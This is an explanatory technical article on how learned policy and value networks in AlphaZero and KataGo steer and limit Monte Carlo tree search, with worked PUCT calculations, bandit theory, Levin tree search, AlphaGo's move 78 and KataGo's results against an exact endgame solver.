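# How learned policy priors bias and limit the search meant to correct them

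## How a network and a search work together

AlphaZero and KataGo are programs that play board games better than any human. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu began a little later. Each combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and immediately picks out a few likely moves, much as a strong player senses where to play before working anything out. The search then tries those moves, follows the possible replies, and chooses the move that holds up best.

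Combining a network with a search works extremely well. The search is partly meant to correct the network's mistakes, but the network also determines which lines of play the search examines and how good their outcomes look, so some mistakes remain even after extensive searching. Researchers have beaten KataGo with programs that lose to human amateurs, which would be hard to explain if the search were an independent check.

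### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, or 361 points. A stone stays where it is placed unless the opponent captures it. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

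Much of Go strategy follows from this rule. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. White would have to fill both to capture the group, but a white stone in the first eye has no liberties, so it cannot stay there while White prepares to fill the second. White can never capture such a group, so players call it alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is dead, meaning its owner cannot save it, though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the one with fewer liberties usually dies first, so a player who miscounts by one liberty can lose a large part of the board.

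A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores the points it occupies or surrounds. Human players agree on which groups are dead and remove them before counting. Programs often train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which skip this step and count every stone still on the board, so a program that passes too soon can lose a game it had in effect won. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, relaxed the rules slightly for KataGo's training so that the program need not capture dead stones inside provably safe territory.

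### What the network supplies

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, write the network as a function of the board position s:

(p, v) = f(s)

The first output, p, gives every possible move a probability. In Go that makes 362 numbers, one for each point and one for the pass. The policy network produces these probabilities, and the probability it gives a move before any search is that move's prior, P. The second output, v, is a single number from the value network that estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero uses a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, but a winning chance between 0 and 1 works equally well and is easier to read. In both AlphaZero and KataGo, the policy and value "networks" are two outputs of one network. They share most of their internal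 workings, so the same error in assessing the board can affect both.

The network computes both outputs for a new position in a single pass, without looking ahead by trying moves. It relies on what it learned from millions of positions in training.

### One visit of the search

Go has far too many continuations for a program to try them all. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, programmers long thought a search must miss no move, since one that looks harmless may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, instead samples lines of play and deliberately skips most moves. In Go, it did much better than the exhaustive methods. Plaat says it needs a picture of the possibilities that is reliable on average.

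The search keeps a tree of positions. The position on the board is the root, and each branch is a move. For every move in the tree the search stores the prior P, the number of visits so far, n, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set out the steps of a visit for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of using the rules. AlphaZero's visits run in much the same way:

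1. Select. Starting at the root, the search takes the move with the highest total of Q and a bonus, then does the same in the next position, until it arrives at one that is not yet in the tree. The bonus is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits (the rule is PUCT).
2. Expand. The search adds the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. The network runs once on the new position. Its policy output supplies the priors for the moves from there, and its value output supplies v, the leaf evaluation.
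4. Back up. The search carries v back along the path to the root and updates the average of each move on the way: Q becomes (nQ + v)/(n + 1), and n goes up by one. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value changes sides at each step.

Programs before AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, did step 3 at least partly by playing the game out to the end with quick or random moves, which is where the name Monte Carlo comes from. The value network replaced these playouts. AlphaZero scores a position by the rules only when a line of play reaches the end of the game, and these are the only scores in the search that don't come from the network. This doesn't happen often during most of a game of Go, because the end is much too far off. MuZero uses the network's value throughout, even at the end of the game.

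The table illustrates these steps for a hypothetical position with three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The evaluations are invented and stand for the player's chance of winning. KataGo's selection rule produces the order of visits from these numbers.

| Visit | Move tried | Leaf evaluation | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
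| 1 | A | 0.48 | 0.48 | none yet |
| 2 | A | 0.36 | 0.42 | none yet |
| 3 | B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 4 | B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 5 | B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 6 | A | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 7 | B | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The first visit goes to A solely because of its prior. The second goes one move deeper through A and finds that the opponent has an awkward reply. A's average drops enough that the search tries B, which looks better. The search returns to A at visit 6 because A's large prior keeps its bonus high. With a budget of seven visits, the program plays B, the most-visited move. The network alone would have played A, so the search has corrected it. But the search never visited C, so the table would not show whether C was the only winning move.

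Real search budgets are larger than the example's. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move during training, and AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in play, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Go also has hundreds of legal moves, compared with three in the example.

### Training the network on the search

AlphaZero's network begins with random settings and learns only from self-play. In each position of a game the program runs a search, then picks a move with a probability in proportion to its visits. For the purposes of training it keeps two things from that position: the share of visits each move received, π, and, once the game is over, the result z. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

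l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards the visit shares, and the third only keeps the parameters small. In the example above, training would push the priors from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.43, 0.57 and 0. The next search from a similar position would begin with B and could use its visits on the moves that follow. The improved network guides the next games, those games yield better targets, and the cycle repeats. For Go, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 21 million games in 34 hours.

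AlphaGo Zero, which trained in nearly the same way, won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently arrived at the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it Expert Iteration. They describe the search as a slow expert and the network as a fast apprentice. The apprentice imitates the expert, and the expert then uses the apprentice's suggestions to search better. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search finds a strong action for one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network can generalise.

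Anthony and colleagues trained a network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, by having it copy a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When they added the network's suggestions to the search as a prior, the search won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the plain search's budget gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. The good prior helped far more than the extra searching, which suggests that the quality of play may also depend heavily on the prior when the prior is wrong.

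### Why more search should help

There are strong reasons to expect a search to correct its network. A network may miss a capture that is five moves away but detect it from one move away, and the search gives the network that later position to evaluate. Anthony and colleagues compare this to human players, who correct inaccurate intuitions by looking ahead. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors "tend to cancel out" when a search averages evaluations over a large subtree. Older chess programs instead pass the evaluation of the single best line up the tree, so one badly wrong evaluation can reach the root. In two-player games like these, this family of searches also provably converges on the value of the position under best play by both sides, if the search runs without limit.

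Measurements support this. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) tested a fully trained version of the program in Go, varying only how long it could search before each move. Its strength rose by more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, as search time increased from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. The paper compares this gap to the one between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 1,000 points behind can expect to win about one game in 300. The network had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second, so the gain came from searching up to 500 times longer than in training.

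In Atari video games, however, the same program improved only slightly with longer searches and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The 2019 paper attributes this to a less accurate learned model, whose errors the longer searches did not correct.

Even in Go, none of these arguments rules out a blind spot, a class of situations that the network misjudges in the same way every time. Averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. The theorem concerns a search without limit, and guarantees little after 800 visits or even 800,000. An Elo rating is based on the results of whole games against ordinary opponents, so weakness in a rare kind of position that those opponents never bring about hardly affects it.

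The search relies on the same network it is meant to correct. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that in AlphaZero, the network's policy output guides where the search explores, and its value output evaluates the positions where the search stops. If the policy output gives the right move a tiny prior, the search may hardly try it. Even when the search does try the move, it can still reject it if the value output misjudges the positions that follow. Wu notes a mild form of the problem in ordinary training, where a search with a small budget "usually does not deviate much from the policy prior" and so the network can learn little from it.

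Training adds another difficulty. The network learns to copy the search through a form of distillation, giving immediately the answer that the slower process worked out. The search record it learns from is very small (Anthony and colleagues put it at well under a kilobyte) and contains a preference among moves without the lines of play that justified it. The network can therefore learn to play a move without learning what the move was for, and go on preferring it in positions where the reason no longer applies.

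## How the prior decides what the search examines

In the worked example above, the search made seven visits and none went to move C, which had a prior of 0.1. Searches of many thousands of visits neglect moves with smaller priors in the same way. How many visits the search makes before it first examines a move depends on the rule it uses to pick the next move.

### The selection rule

Wu gives KataGo's version of this rule, PUCT. At every position on the way down the tree, the search computes a score for each legal move c and follows the highest:

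score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the move's average value, called Q in the previous section, P(c) is its prior, and N(c) is its number of visits so far. The N under the root sign is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant 1.1 sets the weight of the bonus relative to the value.

Because the bonus is proportional to the prior, a move with a prior of 0.3 starts with thirty times the bonus of a move with a prior of 0.01. Visits to other moves raise N, so the bonus of a neglected move slowly grows. Wu points out that if all moves looked equally good, visits would be roughly proportional to the priors.

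A move the search hasn't tried has no average value, so the program has to assume one. KataGo assumes that the move is somewhat worse than what the search has seen so far. It takes the average value of the current position and subtracts 0.2·√E, where E is the sum of the priors of the moves already tried. Once the search has tried the moves that hold most of the prior, this reduction is close to its full size of 0.2. KataGo scores wins and losses on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.2 is ten percentage points of winning chance.

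The earlier example put winning chances between 0 and 1 directly into the formula. After two visits, both to A, A scored 0.420 + 0.311 = 0.731. B scored 0.420 − 0.155 + 0.467 = 0.732, so it got the third visit by a margin of 0.001. Before the seventh visit, B scored 0.86, A 0.80 and C 0.61.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. A standard solution, UCB1, scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player has tried it, and always plays the machine with the highest score. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied UCB1 at every position of a search tree, treating each move as a machine. They called the result UCT, and Go programs soon adopted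 it.

UCB1 has to play every machine once before it can compare them, which is expensive with hundreds of moves to choose from. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, added a predictor that gives each machine a weight before play begins, and penalised machines with low weights. Rosin proved that over n plays the expected loss, compared with playing the best machine every time, is at most

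17 · √(n log n) / M

where M is the weight of the best machine. This is a good guarantee if the predictor favours the right machine. If M is only 0.001, the formula promises nothing until about 6.5 billion plays, because the loss can never exceed 1 per play anyway (Rosin notes that the constant 17 is loose). Rosin also proved that in a short enough run the algorithm never touches machines with very low weights. That was part of the attraction, since it saves plays whenever the predictor is right about them.

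AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, used a formula that multiplies a bonus by the prior, and AlphaZero and KataGo kept it. Rosin's proof does not cover this formula, which *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) describes as handcrafted and at most loosely inspired by Rosin's work.

### The wait for a first visit

Suppose one move has a prior near 1 and has taken nearly all of the N visits at a position, while another has a small prior P and no visits. The average value of the position is then practically that of the favoured move. The favoured move's own bonus has shrunk to about 1.1/√N, which is negligible when N is large. The untried move gets its first visit once its bonus makes up for the reduction of 0.2:

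1.1 · P · √N > 0.2, which means N > (0.2 / (1.1 · P))²

| Prior of the untried move | Visits to the position before the move's first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 330 |
| 0.001 | about 33,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 3.3 million |

If the calculation includes the favoured move's small bonus, the first wait rises to about 500 visits and the others hardly change. A prior ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer, because a move's bonus grows only with the square root of N.

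KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, allows 500 visits per move. By this formula, a search of that size leaves out every root move with a prior below about 1%. At most 100 moves can have a prior of 1% or more, so on an empty board at least 262 of the 362 options have priors below 1%. Very few of these are worth examining, and leaving them out lets the search look much further ahead along the other moves.

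A bad result for the favoured move does not shorten the wait for an untried move. As the favoured move's value falls, it lowers the position's average, and with it the value KataGo assigns to untried moves. Moves already visited keep their own averages, so they look better by comparison, but an untried move stays 0.2 below the position's average.

After the first visit to a move, the value network's evaluation replaces the assumed one. If it is high, the search soon returns to that move. But the network can misjudge the position, and Wu observed in informal tests that a good move might get a poor first evaluation and then no further search.

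All these figures come from a simplified formula, and KataGo departs from it in several ways. During training, it adds random noise to the priors at the root and drops the reduction there, so the search first tries a move after roughly 1/P visits. For a prior of 0.001, that is 1,000 visits instead of 33,000. For ordinary play, the settings file as of May 2024 has an exploration constant of 1.0 and a separate logarithmic constant of 0.45, and it halves the maximum reduction at the root to 0.1. With the 1.0 alone, the search would first try a move with a prior of 0.001 after about 10,000 visits at the root and 40,000 deeper in the tree. The logarithmic term presumably lowers both numbers. The newer settings also make the search explore more in volatile positions and use an "optimistic" policy for some of its exploration. These changes alter the numbers considerably, but the search still needs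 many visits before it tries a move with a tiny prior.

### How waits compound

Some good plans in Go start with a move that looks bad. For instance, a player might sacrifice a few stones and gain from it only with the next move. The search has to find both moves before it can evaluate either one correctly.

Suppose the sacrifice has a prior of 0.01, and the positions after it look 0.5 worse than the favoured line until the search finds the follow-up. The follow-up also has a prior of 0.01 and also looks 0.5 worse than its best rival at first. (The opponent's reply in between is obvious, with a prior near 1, so it adds no delay.) For a move that has had n visits and trails by 0.5, the next visit comes when

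1.1 · 0.01 · √N / (1 + n) = 0.5

With n = 0 this gives N ≈ 2,100, the number of visits a position needs before the search first tries one such move. The follow-up is only available after the sacrifice, so the sacrifice must collect about 2,100 visits before the search tries the follow-up, while still looking 0.5 worse than the favoured line. Setting n to 2,100 makes √N about 2,100 times larger, so N is about 9 billion. A third disfavoured move would raise N above 10²³.

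This calculation is also only illustrative, since real evaluations do not stay fixed at 0.5 below the favourite, and a good value network may rate a promising sacrifice highly before the search reaches the follow-up. The result is very sensitive to the prior. If both moves had priors of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same formula would give roughly 10,000 visits, which is well within reach of a strong program. The policy network therefore needs to give the two moves only modest priors, but if it doesn't, more computing power is a poor substitute.

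### Search as a compromise with the prior

Grill and colleagues found a compact description of where the visits end up. They showed that the shares of visits to the different moves approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N)

Here q(a) is the search's current average value for move a, A is the number of legal moves, and c is the exploration constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two distributions diverge. The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from y, and the second is a penalty for differing from the prior. Once N is much larger than A, λ is close to c/√N, so a hundred times as many visits make the penalty ten times weaker.

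The best y has an explicit form:

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. When the favoured move has nearly all the visits, a move that looks worse by an amount δ gets a share of about λP/δ. For a prior of 0.01 and a deficit of 0.5, that comes to about 22 visits out of a million. If the move looked as good as the favourite, it would get about 10,000.

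Once the search has found that a neglected move is better, the penalty does not by itself keep the search close to a bad prior for long. If the move's average is 0.2 above the old favourite's, then after 10,000 visits in Go the ideal distribution gives the favourite only about 5% and the better move nearly all the rest, however small its prior was.

The difficulty is that the search can only learn q by visiting moves. For an unvisited move, q is an assumed value, and if it is wrong, the distribution that is best for it may be a poor one. Grill and colleagues count it as a weakness of AlphaZero's rule that some actions "would require a large simulation budget to be sampled even once". Actual visit shares can also lag behind the ideal ones. If the ideal distribution stays constant, the paper's bound on the gap for any one move is (A − 1)/(A + N), which for Go is 0.31 at AlphaZero's 800 visits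 and below 0.004 at 100,000.

The paper's experiments used the ideal distribution directly, both to guide the search and to choose and learn from moves. In the Atari game Ms Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, this did much better than MuZero's usual method at 5 simulations per move and about as well at around 24. The new method helps when simulations are few, but it still calculates the distribution from the priors and the values the search has found.

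### Correct in the limit

Given unlimited time, a search with this kind of bonus visits every move whose prior is above zero, because the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing. This guarantee can have little practical value. UCT's average performance, for example, eventually approaches the best possible, but *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that UCT may first need a number of visits at least doubly exponential in the depth of the best line.

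*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proof and extended the result to the rule that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use. Its test case is a chain of D decisions. At each one, the player can stop and take a reward or continue. Stopping at once gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping one step later gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. A player who never stops gets a reward of 1. The prior is neutral, with a probability of one half for each option.

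Each step along the chain looks slightly worse than stopping, so the search keeps going back to the early exits. Orseau and Munos show that if a position needs m visits, the position before it needs at least (m/(cD))², where c is the exploration constant times the prior of one half. This is the same squaring as in the sacrifice example, with a deficit of 1/D instead of 0.5. For 20 decisions and c = 2, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ visits (more than 10⁷⁷). The paper gives 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently because it uses natural logarithms where the formula has base 2. Trying every path through the same tree would take about two million steps.

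Orseau and Munos designed the chain to mislead the search, and they note that a program could escape the bound by never revisiting finished lines. A value network that recognised the final reward from a distance would also escape it. The result therefore does not predict how KataGo plays an ordinary game. But it means that, even with a neutral prior, convergence in the limit is no reason to trust a search at any budget a computer can reach.

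### A search with an explicit price for a bad prior

For some other problems there is a method with a guarantee at finite budgets, and the guarantee contains the policy's probabilities. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced Levin tree search for puzzles in which a single player looks for any sequence of moves that reaches a goal. For each sequence, let d be its length and π the product of the policy's probabilities along it. The search examines sequences in increasing order of d/π. It finds a solution after examining at most

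d / π

positions, with d and π taken from the solution for which this ratio is lowest.

To prove this, let C be that lowest ratio. Every line the search has examined by the time it reaches the solution has a ratio of at most C, so its length is at most C times its probability. The probabilities of separate lines add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most C.

If a solution has three moves, two with a probability of 0.01 each and one with a probability near 1, the product is about 0.0001 and Levin tree search needs at most about 30,000 steps. PUCT needed about 9 billion visits for a similar pair of unlikely moves in the sacrifice example. The two tasks differ, but so does the growth in search effort. Each further unlikely move multiplies the number of steps in Levin tree search, whereas it roughly squares the number of visits in PUCT.

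The length of the search still depends on the policy. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound on this length that is smaller than the upper bound only by a factor of roughly the number of actions times the average depth of the search. If the policy gives the solution a probability of one in a billion, the search will be long.

Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their policy network solved about 65% of the levels when it played a single sequence without search, and all 1,000 with the search. The same search with a uniform policy, which gives every move an equal chance, solved only 88 within 100,000 steps per level. Although the learned policy helped greatly, its mistakes made a few levels much slower to solve. The search solved 998 levels in about 2.7 million steps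 and took another 3.9 million to solve the remaining two. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to training, because the network had learned only from levels it could already solve. Mixing 1% of a uniform policy into the network's probabilities cut the total from 6.6 million to 5 million steps, although easy levels took slightly longer.

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to the reasoning steps of language models. Levin tree search's guarantee does not carry over to Go, because a player cannot choose the opponent's moves, and one line that ends well proves little unless the plan works against every reply. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) still limits the whole family of methods to problems with one agent and no chance events. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024)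 compares a newer variant with Monte Carlo tree search on the misleading chain, but notes that the comparison does not mean the variant is better suited to games with an opponent.

### Move 78

The best-known case of a strong program missing an unlikely move came in March 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a leading Go professional. AlphaGo won the first three games but lost the fourth after Lee surprised the commentators with move 78 (counting both players' moves). According to WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, wrote that the program made its mistake at move 79. Its value network then put its chance of winning at around 70%, and the estimate plunged only at move 87. The news site beSUCCESS quoted David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that it was hard to know where the program's knowledge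 had holes, and hard to find them through internal testing alone.

Accounts of the match often report that AlphaGo had given move 78 a chance of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy network, unlike AlphaZero's, had learned from records of human games to predict which move a strong player would choose. The figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not a judgment that the move was bad. But AlphaGo's search used these predictions as its prior, so it spent little effort on moves that people seldom play.

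*Move 37*, an online account of the second game, attaches the same figure to a move that AlphaGo itself played. There the search overruled the prior and chose a move that its policy network thought almost no human would make. If both reports are right, a prior of 1 in 10,000 was a serious obstacle for AlphaGo but did not settle the matter. (The 3.3 million visits calculated above for such a prior apply to KataGo's formula, and AlphaGo's settings were different.)

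A tiny prior could explain why AlphaGo did not anticipate move 78, since its search on the previous turn would have examined that reply little, if at all. But it cannot explain AlphaGo's misjudgment over the next eight moves, because once Lee had placed the stone, every line AlphaGo searched started from a position that included it. AlphaGo still rated its chances at about 70%, so either the search kept missing the strongest continuations, or it reached them and the value network misjudged the resulting positions.

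## How the evaluation can mislead a search that looks in the right place

AlphaGo's misjudgment after move 78 could have come from neglected moves or from wrong scores, and the two failures need different remedies. More visits eventually reach a neglected move. If the search has tried the right move and rejected it because of a wrong score, extra visits help only when they reach the end of the game or later positions that the value network judges correctly.

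The record of a search usually shows which failure occurred. If the right move has hardly any visits, its low prior is the likely cause. If it has hundreds of visits and still a poor average value, the evaluation is wrong.

### How an average can hide a losing line

Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B. B gives a winning chance of 0.60, and the value network scores it correctly. A loses by force, but only to one line of play, and the network scores the positions after A at 0.70 until that line is nearly complete. At that point the score drops to 0.05. If 1,000 visits have gone through A and 50 of them got that far, A's average is

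(950 · 0.70 + 50 · 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.6675

The search has reached the losing position 50 times and still ranks A first. A minimax search (the method of older chess programs, which counts only the line in which both sides play their best moves) would cut A's value to 0.05 as soon as it found that the player cannot escape the losing line.

The average eventually falls, because once the search finds that one of the opponent's replies is strong, the selection rule sends more visits to that reply. If every further visit reached the bad position, A would fall below 0.60 after 123 more visits. But the delay grows with the number of wrong scores already in the average. After 100,000 visits in the same proportions, the same drop would take about 12,300 more.

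A refutation that needs several accurate moves takes even longer to find. Suppose the opponent must find three, and the search gives each of them a tenth of the visits at its position. Then only one visit in 1,000 follows all three moves and reaches the true value, and A's average is 0.699. As in the sacrifice example, the search has to discover the last of these moves before the earlier ones can look good, and at each position the old scores keep the average high for a while.

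If the network misjudges every position the search can reach, searching longer won't correct the error. If it scores every position 0.70, for example, the average is 0.70 after a thousand evaluations or a million.

Averaging can mislead a search even when every leaf evaluation is correct. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studied UCT, which has no learned prior, on artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves gives up the win with a fixed probability, called the critical rate.

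In a game with two moves in every position and a critical rate of 1, a winning player always has one good move and one blunder. The good move leads to a won position and the blunder to a lost one, but the difference shrinks deeper in the tree because both sides can blunder. By the paper's formulas, all the positions two moves deep are wins for the player if the first move was right, compared with half if it was wrong. At six moves deep, the shares are 69% and 66%. Deep positions far outnumber shallow ones, so a search that spreads its visits evenly gets almost the same average for both moves.

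In games with a critical rate of 1, UCT chose worse moves as its budget grew from 10 visits towards 100,000, whatever the other settings. At a rate of 0.9 the decline depended on how many moves each position offered and how widely the search explored, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax search had the same problem at rates of 0.7 and above, so replacing the average with a minimax value does not always fix it. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not show the effect in a real game, but they estimated critical rates in chess with the engine Stockfish and found rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled. A good prior should weaken the effect, since it keeps most visits away from the blunders that distort the averages.

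### Horizons and traps

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the "horizon effect", the errors that arise when a search stops before the end of the game and relies on an estimate. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, wrote that for a program that searches this way, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If it gives up a rook first, the loss of the queen is delayed until the eighth move, beyond the search's depth. The program now appears to lose only a rook, so it sacrifices the rook and then loses the queen as well.

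The standard example in Go is the ladder. A group with one liberty left extends by a stone and gains a second liberty, which the attacker's next stone takes away. This can continue across the board. Each extension postpones the capture and adds a stone to the eventual loss, but the group appears to be surviving if the search stops after a few moves.

Chess programs reduce the problem by continuing through any pending captures before they score a position. KataGo's search has no fixed depth, and it looks far ahead along the moves it favours but only a short way along the others. Its value network helps, because it can often recognise a dead group many moves before the capture. When it doesn't, the program relies on the search getting close enough to the capture for the network's score to change.

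A selective search can miss even a short forced loss. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a search trap as a position from which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. The trap's level is that number of moves, so an exhaustive search from the preceding position can detect the trap by looking one move deeper than its level. In grandmaster chess games, about 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves (counting both players' moves) gave the player to move a chance to enter a trap of level 5 or less.

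Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT as much search as minimax needed to identify a trap. On their scale from −1 to 1, a move into a trap should score −1.

| Level of the trap | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT gave forced losses in level-5 and level-7 traps nearly the same score as its best move. Too few visits might explain this, so Ramanujan and colleagues also started the search inside the trap, where every visit had to pass through it. With ten times the effort of minimax, UCT identified the level-3 trap, but its scores for the deeper traps generally stayed above −0.15, although it found the level-7 trap in some runs. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, following promising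 lines that the opponent could avoid.

These experiments used plain UCT, and a value network would recognise many such traps immediately. Ramanujan and colleagues also expected traps to be very rare in Go, because the result depends on territory all over the board and games do not end abruptly. But their definition of a trap requires the game to end within a few moves, and in Go the loss of a huge group can decide the game a hundred moves before it ends, as happens when KataGo misjudges cyclic groups.

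### KataGo against an exact solver

Nobody knows the true value of most Go positions, so it is usually impossible to say how often a program's evaluation is wrong. Some endgames are an exception. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In these problems, most of the board is settled, and the remaining fights are small and independent of each other. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

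The solver in the study relies on this independence. It identifies the stones and territory that are already safe, divides the rest of the board into separate fights, and analyses each one separately. It then combines the results using combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts. This lets it solve endgames of more than 60 moves, which are far too long for a search of the whole board.

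The solver needs clear borders between the fights, so Husna and Müller also used modified versions of the problems in which safe stones separate the fights. They created 126 more positions by having the solver play out nine of the modified problems perfectly. A further 371 came from simplified versions of one large problem, C.11. They tested two KataGo networks, a strong one and a much smaller, weaker one, and counted a move as correct if it was one of the solver's optimal moves. The percentages are averages over five runs.

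| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems have only one or two. On the hard problems, a short search helped the strong network much more than the weak one.

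Husna and Müller then doubled the budget ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but still answered only about 60% of the original and modified problems correctly at the largest budget. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. The size of that decline is uncertain, because one changed answer in a set of 22 problems moves the rate by 4.5 percentage points, and KataGo's choices varied considerably between runs. Still, a thousand times more search did not bring KataGo close to perfect play, even though the solver's answers show that every position was won.

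KataGo with the strong network also played matches against the solver, taking White in 120 of the positions from perfect games. It kept the win in 109 (90.8%) and made at least one losing move in each of the other 11. It won all 333 matches that started from the simplified C.11 positions. Husna and Müller give KataGo's budget in these matches as 500 visits per move, but *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis on which their paper is based, gives it as 100.

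Many of the mistakes involved long corridors, narrow strips of open territory whose values differ only slightly. KataGo often chose a simple capture worth a little less. When one move was the best by the solver's measure of local gain, KataGo's strong network with 100 visits chose it in 85% of the positions from perfect games, although it found a winning move in 97.6%. It had learned to find winning moves better than to judge how much each move was worth, and such misjudgments can lose a game decided by half a point.

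### Two problems that more search did not solve

In the original problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that the policy network gave K1 a prior of about 10%, and gave the losing moves J13, E5 and F11 priors of 35%, 17% and 11%. By the formula in the previous section, the search first tries a move with a 10% prior after only a handful of visits. KataGo therefore searched K1 early, and failed because of how it evaluated the positions that followed.

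J13 started with a high prior, but its share of the search shrank as the search continued. K1's estimated value rose for a while and then fell back. F11 started with a low prior but gradually gained a larger share, and after 25,600 visits almost all the search went to it. KataGo still had not chosen K1 after 200,000 visits. It estimated White's winning chance at 30 to 34% for each of these moves, when the true figure was 100% for K1 and zero for the others.

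Small differences between wrong scores can have a large effect in a long search. By Grill and colleagues' formula for visit shares, with KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.1 gets only about 1% of the visits after 100,000 visits if it looks 1.5 percentage points worse than the favourite. The same gap matters much less after 100 visits. A long search therefore gives almost all its visits to the move with the best average, which is useful if the differences are real. In C.3 the differences were errors, and the search settled on F11.

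This may also help explain why the strong network did worse with very large budgets. Its policy alone was right on 58% of the original problems, and a short search still gives the policy a lot of weight. The weak network's policy was right on only 40%, so a long search had fewer correct answers to overturn. Husna and Müller did not test this explanation.

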